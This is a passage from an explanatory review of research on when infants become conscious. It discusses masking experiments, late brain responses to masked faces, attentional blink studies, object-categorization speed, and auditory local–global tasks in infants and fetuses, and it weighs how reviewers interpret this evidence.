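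The researchers showed a face for 250 ms alongside three scrambled faces and measured how long infants looked at the display. Dots on the display either vanished with the face or remained for another 250 ms. Infants of 7 and 8 months looked longer when the dots vanished with the face, as expected if the lingering dots hid the face. Younger infants looked equally long in both cases.

A lack of difference could mean that the younger infants had not noticed the faces, so a second experiment compared masked faces with displays without a face. The 3- to 6-month-olds looked longer at the masked faces, while the 7- and 8-month-olds showed no significant preference. The younger infants could apparently see faces that the dots hid from older ones. A continuous ring, which should be a stronger mask than four dots, also failed to hide the face from 5- and 6-month-olds. *Metacontrast masking is ineffective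 in the first 6 months of life* (2024), by the same researchers, reports a similar result with 168 infants. In metacontrast, another kind of masking, the mask follows the target and does not overlap it.

Nakashima and colleagues attribute these results to immature recurrent processing, in which signals pass back from higher to lower visual areas or sideways within an area. On this account, lingering dots hide a face by disrupting these signals, so they can't hide it from an infant who sees without such signals. Postmortem studies of infant brains support this explanation by showing that feedback connections between visual areas are still immature at 4 months.

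The masks in the 2013 study resembled the face in size and shape and appeared before and after it in the stream, whereas the dots and rings surrounded the face without covering it. A pattern in the same place as the face can interfere with the first signals travelling up through the visual system, and this interference does not require mature feedback. Nakashima and colleagues distinguish metacontrast from simpler kinds of masking that do occur early in infancy. The 5-month-olds in the looking study turned toward masked faces only when the faces lasted at least 150 ms. The masks probably limited what these infants saw, although a very short display may be hard for a young infant to see even without a mask.

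The findings are a bigger problem for explaining the late response at 5 months. Ignition depends on feedback, and if feedback is immature at this age, the weak nonlinear response may have a cause other than ignition. For example, a mask that blocks early signals could make a face suddenly detectable at a certain duration without ignition.

Passos-Ferreira considers three interpretations of the masking results. Young infants may lack the necessary recurrent processing and therefore lack visual consciousness. They may lack it but be visually conscious anyway, in which case theories that require it are wrong. Or they may have early feedback within the visual areas, which would be enough for conscious vision, but lack the later feedback from frontal and parietal areas that masking disrupts. Passos-Ferreira regards the third as perhaps the most attractive for supporters of recurrent processing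 theory, though somewhat speculative. It is compatible with 5-month-olds having visual experiences, but it would count against interpreting their late response as ignition, which requires that later feedback.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Common-onset visual masking in infancy* (2006), Kotsoni, Mareschal and colleagues flashed a pattern 15 times with four dots around it, then showed infants that pattern beside a new one. Infants preferred the familiar pattern if the dots had vanished with it, but had no preference if the dots had stayed for another 93 ms. In 6-month-olds, the lingering dots also changed the brain's response at about 300 ms. The disagreement may be partly because these infants had to remember a pattern, which is harder than noticing a face. The age at which this kind of masking begins to work remains uncertain.

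The study did not compare seen and unseen faces at a fixed duration, and even accurate thresholds would not make up for this. A longer display gives an infant's brain more information about the face, which could strengthen the late response whether or not the infant consciously sees the face. Kouider and colleagues acknowledged in the 2013 paper that their results do not directly prove that infants have subjective experience.

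## Replication and later tests in infants

A direct replication of the 2013 study would show masked faces to new infants for several durations above and below the visibility threshold, and test whether the late slow wave jumps at that threshold. No independent laboratory appears to have published one, so the central finding still comes from the original sample. Cohen and colleagues reused the method, but with adults.

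Researchers have since tested the idea in other ways. Some have looked for further similarities between the late slow wave and the P3b. Others have looked in infants for a different sign of conscious access found in adults. Much of this work is not fully independent, because it involved Kouider, Stanislas Dehaene or Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, who all co-wrote the 2013 paper.

### Surprise and confidence with masked pictures

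Kouider, Long and colleagues used masked pictures to study how the brains of 12-month-olds respond to surprise. The infants first learned that one sound went with faces and another with flowers. On two thirds of the later trials, one of the sounds came 500 ms before a masked picture and matched the picture's category three times out of four. The other trials had no sound.

The late slow wave was larger when the picture belonged to the unexpected category (p = 0.0013). The P1, the earliest wave, was larger for expected pictures (p = 0.014), which the researchers attributed to attention. In adults, the P3b also grows when a stimulus is unexpected, another property it shares with the late slow wave.

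This makes the match between the two waves more plausible, but a response to novelty is not necessarily a sign of conscious access. The pictures all lasted about 100 ms, close to the assumed threshold, so the experiment could not reveal a jump in the response at that threshold. The researchers suggested that the infants were conscious of the surprising pictures, but this relied on their already accepting the late slow wave as a marker of consciousness.

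Goupil and Kouider came closer to giving infants something like the commentary keys used in blindsight research. In their looking task with 12-month-olds, a masked face appeared on one side, and after a delay a fully visible face appeared there as a reward. After looking to one side, an infant could keep waiting there, switch to the other side or look away. The researchers used how long infants kept waiting as a measure of confidence in their first choice.

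At the longer durations, where infants located the masked face better than chance, they waited longer after looking to the correct side than the wrong one (p < 0.005). At the shorter durations, their waiting time did not depend on whether they were right. The brain response to errors also appeared only at the longer durations. Adults likewise produce this response after errors about stimuli they can report, but not about subliminal ones.

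Goupil and Kouider tested 29 infants aged 18 months, who saw a toy hidden in one of two boxes and pointed to a box 3 to 12 seconds later. The infants searched the box longer when they had chosen correctly. They might do this because they remember the location better, without judging their own accuracy. In that case, search times should have fallen after longer delays as the memory faded, but they did not differ significantly between delays.

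Persistence may therefore be a fair measure of confidence, but it is weaker evidence of consciousness. Rats also wait longer for a reward after some decisions than others, and a simple model that compares the evidence with a decision threshold can account for this. The masked-face task also did not show infants performing accurately without confidence. At the durations where they showed no confidence, they had not located the face either. Adults in the 2007 experiment, by contrast, could compare digits better than chance while denying that they had seen them.

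When adults notice a mistake, a positive wave follows the first error response. The infants did not show this second wave, a result that fits less well with conscious error detection. Goupil and Kouider suggest that the wave may develop later or that eye movements may have hidden it in the recordings.

### The attentional blink

The attentional blink is a failure to notice a second target that follows too soon after a first. In one version, which Dehaene described in his 2026 lectures, adults watch a stream of letters and report the circled ones. They often miss the second circled letter if it appears while they are still processing the first. Adults are likely to miss a second target that appears roughly 200 to 500 ms after the first.

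The usual explanation of the attentional blink is that an early, unconscious stage of perception can process both targets, but a later stage handles only one at a time. The second target is missed if it arrives while the later stage is still processing the first. Hochmann and Kouider (2022), in *Acceleration of information processing en route to perceptual awareness in infancy*, note that adults show the blink only if they consciously perceive the first target. If the same is true of infants, an infant who shows the blink has consciously perceived the first target. The length of the blink also indicates how long the later stage takes to process that target.

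In *Attentional Blink in 7- to 8- Month-Old Infants*, Tsurumi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019) showed infants a stream of pictures for 100 ms each. After confirming that the infants could identify a single face in the stream, they added a second face 200 or 800 ms after the first. The infants identified both faces when they were 800 ms apart but missed the second when the gap was 200 ms. The full study appeared in 2021, and Hokkaido University's *Infants recognize rapid images, just like adults* (2021) presented it as the first demonstration of the attentional blink in preverbal infants.

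Hochmann and Kouider found an attentional blink at 5 and 8 months that became shorter with age. According to Frohlich and Bayne, the same procedure produces a blink of 200 ms in adults and 3-year-olds but 1,200 ms in 5-month-olds. Passos-Ferreira considers this slowness consistent with the delayed late slow wave at the same age. The blink and the slow wave need not be slower by the same factor, since the blink's duration is how long the later stage stays occupied and the wave's latency is when a brain response appears.

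Lee, Tsurumi and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional blink in infants under 7 months*, found a different result in 5- and 6-month-olds. The infants could not identify both targets when they appeared either 200 or 800 ms apart, so the researchers reported no blink. When they removed one target in a second experiment, infants older than 180 days could identify the other, but younger infants still could not. Lee and colleagues concluded that infants of this age may lack the working memory needed to hold both targets.

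*Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants* (Leroy, Naik and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found a blink at 4 months. The researchers used three events instead of a rapid stream of pictures. A teddy bear appeared in the centre of the screen, followed 400, 800 or 1,200 ms later by a face on one side and a scrambled face on the other. The same face reappeared later. The researchers recorded eye movements, pupil size and the brain's response to a flickering background.

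The eye movements and EEG both indicated that infants missed the face at 400 ms. At 800 ms they detected it only on the left, and they needed 1,200 ms to detect it on the right. The left side of the visual field projects to the right half of the brain, so Leroy and colleagues suggest that the two halves process faces at different speeds.

| Age | Study | Result for the second target |
|---|---|---|
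| 4 months | Leroy and colleagues | Missed at 400 ms, detected only on the left at 800 ms, detected on the right at 1,200 ms |
| 5 months | Hochmann and Kouider | Missed for about 1,200 ms |
| 5–6 months | Lee and colleagues | Infants could not identify both targets at 200 or 800 ms |
| 7–8 months | Tsurumi and colleagues | Missed at 200 ms, identified at 800 ms |

The results at 4 months and at 5 to 6 months conflict less than they appear to. To demonstrate a blink, researchers must show that infants miss the second target after a short interval but detect it after a longer one. The youngest infants in the study by Lee and colleagues could not identify even one target among pictures changing every 100 ms, so that experiment could not reveal a blink in them. The slower sequence with the teddy bear and the face was probably easier to follow.

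The infants older than 180 days could identify a single target, so speed alone does not explain their failure with two. But if their attentional blink lasted longer than 800 ms, they would fail at both intervals, as Lee and colleagues observed. An experiment with an interval of 1,200 ms or more could distinguish a long blink from a lack of working memory.

The study by Leroy and colleagues also comes close to comparing seen and unseen stimuli when the display is the same, which the 2013 experiment did not do. Even at intervals long enough for infants to detect the face, they sometimes failed to detect it. The researchers used the variability of brain activity to estimate how strongly each infant had engaged with the teddy bear, and this estimate predicted whether the infant would detect the face on that trial. A difference in the picture cannot explain this result. However, detection is not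 a report of seeing, and Passos-Ferreira points out that an attentional blink might also occur in unconscious perception.

### How quickly infants categorise what they see

Slow visual processing could contribute to the long blink and to young infants' difficulty with rapid streams. Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026), in *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, tested 160 infants in five experiments on how fast they categorize objects. They used frequency tagging, in which pictures from one category recur at a fixed rhythm in a stream of other pictures. If the brain distinguishes that category from the others, part of the EEG signal follows the same rhythm.

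Infants took about seven times as long as adults to categorise objects at 4 months and about three times as long at 9 months, which makes 9-month-olds a little over twice as fast as 4-month-olds. *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group, put 9-month-olds at about three times as fast, because the response of 4-month-olds at 4 Hz (four cycles per second) matched that of 9-month-olds at 12 Hz.

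The researchers also sped up the pictures for adults to imitate the limits on infant vision. At higher speeds, the adults' brain activity still reflected simple visual features but no longer reflected some of the more complex ones that help identify a category. Young infants may therefore represent what they see in less detail and group objects into broader categories.

This makes it harder to treat the length of the blink as a pure measure of the stage associated with conscious access. If infants are slow to recognize a picture as a face, they may miss a second face partly because of a delay before that stage. The late slow wave could also be late partly because the information it depends on arrives late. But frequency tagging measures how fast a stream infants can follow, so a sevenfold difference does not mean that every response to a single picture takes seven times as long.

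### Late responses to unexpected sounds

Researchers can use sounds to test younger infants and fetuses. The main method is the local–global task, which contains two kinds of surprise. A local violation is a sound that differs from those just before it. A global violation is a whole sequence that breaks the pattern of earlier sequences.

Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014), in *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, played sequences of four vowels with matching pictures of a speaking face. In some blocks the usual sequence was a-a-a-i. The final vowel was a local change that infants could learn to expect, so the surprise was an occasional a-a-a-a. Because nothing changes within a-a-a-a, a listener can detect this surprise only by comparing the sequence with a remembered pattern. In other blocks a-a-a-a was the usual sequence and a-a-a-i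 was the rare one.

In adults, a local change evokes an early response even during a coma. Global violations evoke a P300 in adults who are awake and attentive, but not in those who are comatose, asleep or inattentive. Passos-Ferreira considers the response to global violations a better indicator of consciousness than a P300 alone, and knows of no case of people detecting such violations unconsciously.

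Basirat and colleagues tested 29 infants aged 11 to 15 weeks. Local changes evoked an early response from about 180 ms. Global violations evoked a late negative wave over the front of the head, significant from 884 to 1,140 ms. This wave appeared even when the rare sequence contained no local change. The early response also depended somewhat on how rare the sequence was, so the two stages were not completely separate.

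The late response came at about the same latency as the weak late response that 5-month-olds had shown to masked faces. But it was negative over the front of the head, where Koch had described a positive voltage in the 2013 recordings, so it is unclear whether the two are the same wave. The polarity may differ because sounds and pictures engage different brain areas. The sounds were clearly audible, so the experiment did not test whether the response jumps at the threshold of perception.

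The evidence from newborns is much weaker. *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task with tones and recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The analysis included 20 infants aged 13 to 59 days. Local changes had a clear effect between 200 and 400 ms. Global violations had no detectable effect (p = 0.89) between 800 and 1,000 ms, where the researchers had planned to look for the late response.

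Moser and colleagues then ran an exploratory analysis of the 15 infants with complete data and found a difference in the window from 720 to 745 ms. For each type of block, they also compared the five recordings with the most variable heart rates with the five least variable. A variable heart rate is a sign of an active state, and only the active group showed the late response. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons and said the finding needed confirmation. Heart rate also varies in active sleep, so a variable heart rate does not establish that an infant is awake, and sleeping adults do not show the response to global violations.

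Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2021), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, applied the method to 56 fetuses between weeks 25 and 40 of pregnancy and obtained usable brain recordings from 43. They reported signs that fetuses learned the global pattern, but these signs were reliable only after week 35. They concluded that fetuses in the last weeks of pregnancy can consciously process sounds from outside the womb.

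Dehaene-Lambertz has questioned this interpretation, according to Frohlich and Bayne. The fetuses responded to global violations but not to local ones. They may have heard each sequence of four tones as a single sound. A rare sequence would then be just an unusual sound, and detecting it would require only the simpler processing that can occur without consciousness.

### How reviewers weigh the evidence

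In *Perceptual awareness in human infants*, Dehaene-Lambertz (2024) reviewed the field using the brain signatures that global workspace theory associates with conscious perception in adults. She concluded that infants have conscious perception in the second half of their first year. She found the evidence before 5 months "less solid", mainly because there are few studies, and did not rule out short periods of conscious perception before birth. Her conclusion is firmest at the ages where the 2013 results were strongest, but it depends on accepting the adult signatures as valid for infants.

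Frohlich and Bayne combine several markers and conclude that consciousness is probably present by 5 months, if not earlier. Their evidence includes brain networks, the attentional blink and responses to global violations. They also cite the McGurk effect, in which seeing a mouth form one syllable changes the syllable a person hears. Adults lose this effect when they are not aware of the moving mouth, and infants show it consistently from 5 months.

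Frohlich and Bayne do not cite the 2013 study, so their conclusion does not depend on whether its result can be repeated. However, several markers make a stronger case than one only if they can fail independently, and the interpretation of both the blink and the late response to sounds relies heavily on global workspace theory. Frohlich and Bayne's table of key evidence also includes the newborn result without mentioning that the planned test for a late response had failed.

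Other recent accounts differ on when consciousness begins. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the 2013 study for "weak but detectable" responses that suggest an early, primitive form of the global workspace. It also describes views that consciousness begins before birth, at birth, or after six months. In *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, a researcher who works with Moser does not rule out that consciousness begins some weeks before birth.

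Passos-Ferreira argues that the case for consciousness in newborns is strong, though the question remains open. She bases this on responses to global violations, brain networks and the attentional blink, and weighs this evidence against the finding that some kinds of masking fail in young infants. She uses the late slow wave only as secondary evidence. She also acknowledges doubts about the P300 as a marker of consciousness and about whether infants show a genuine attentional blink before 6 months.
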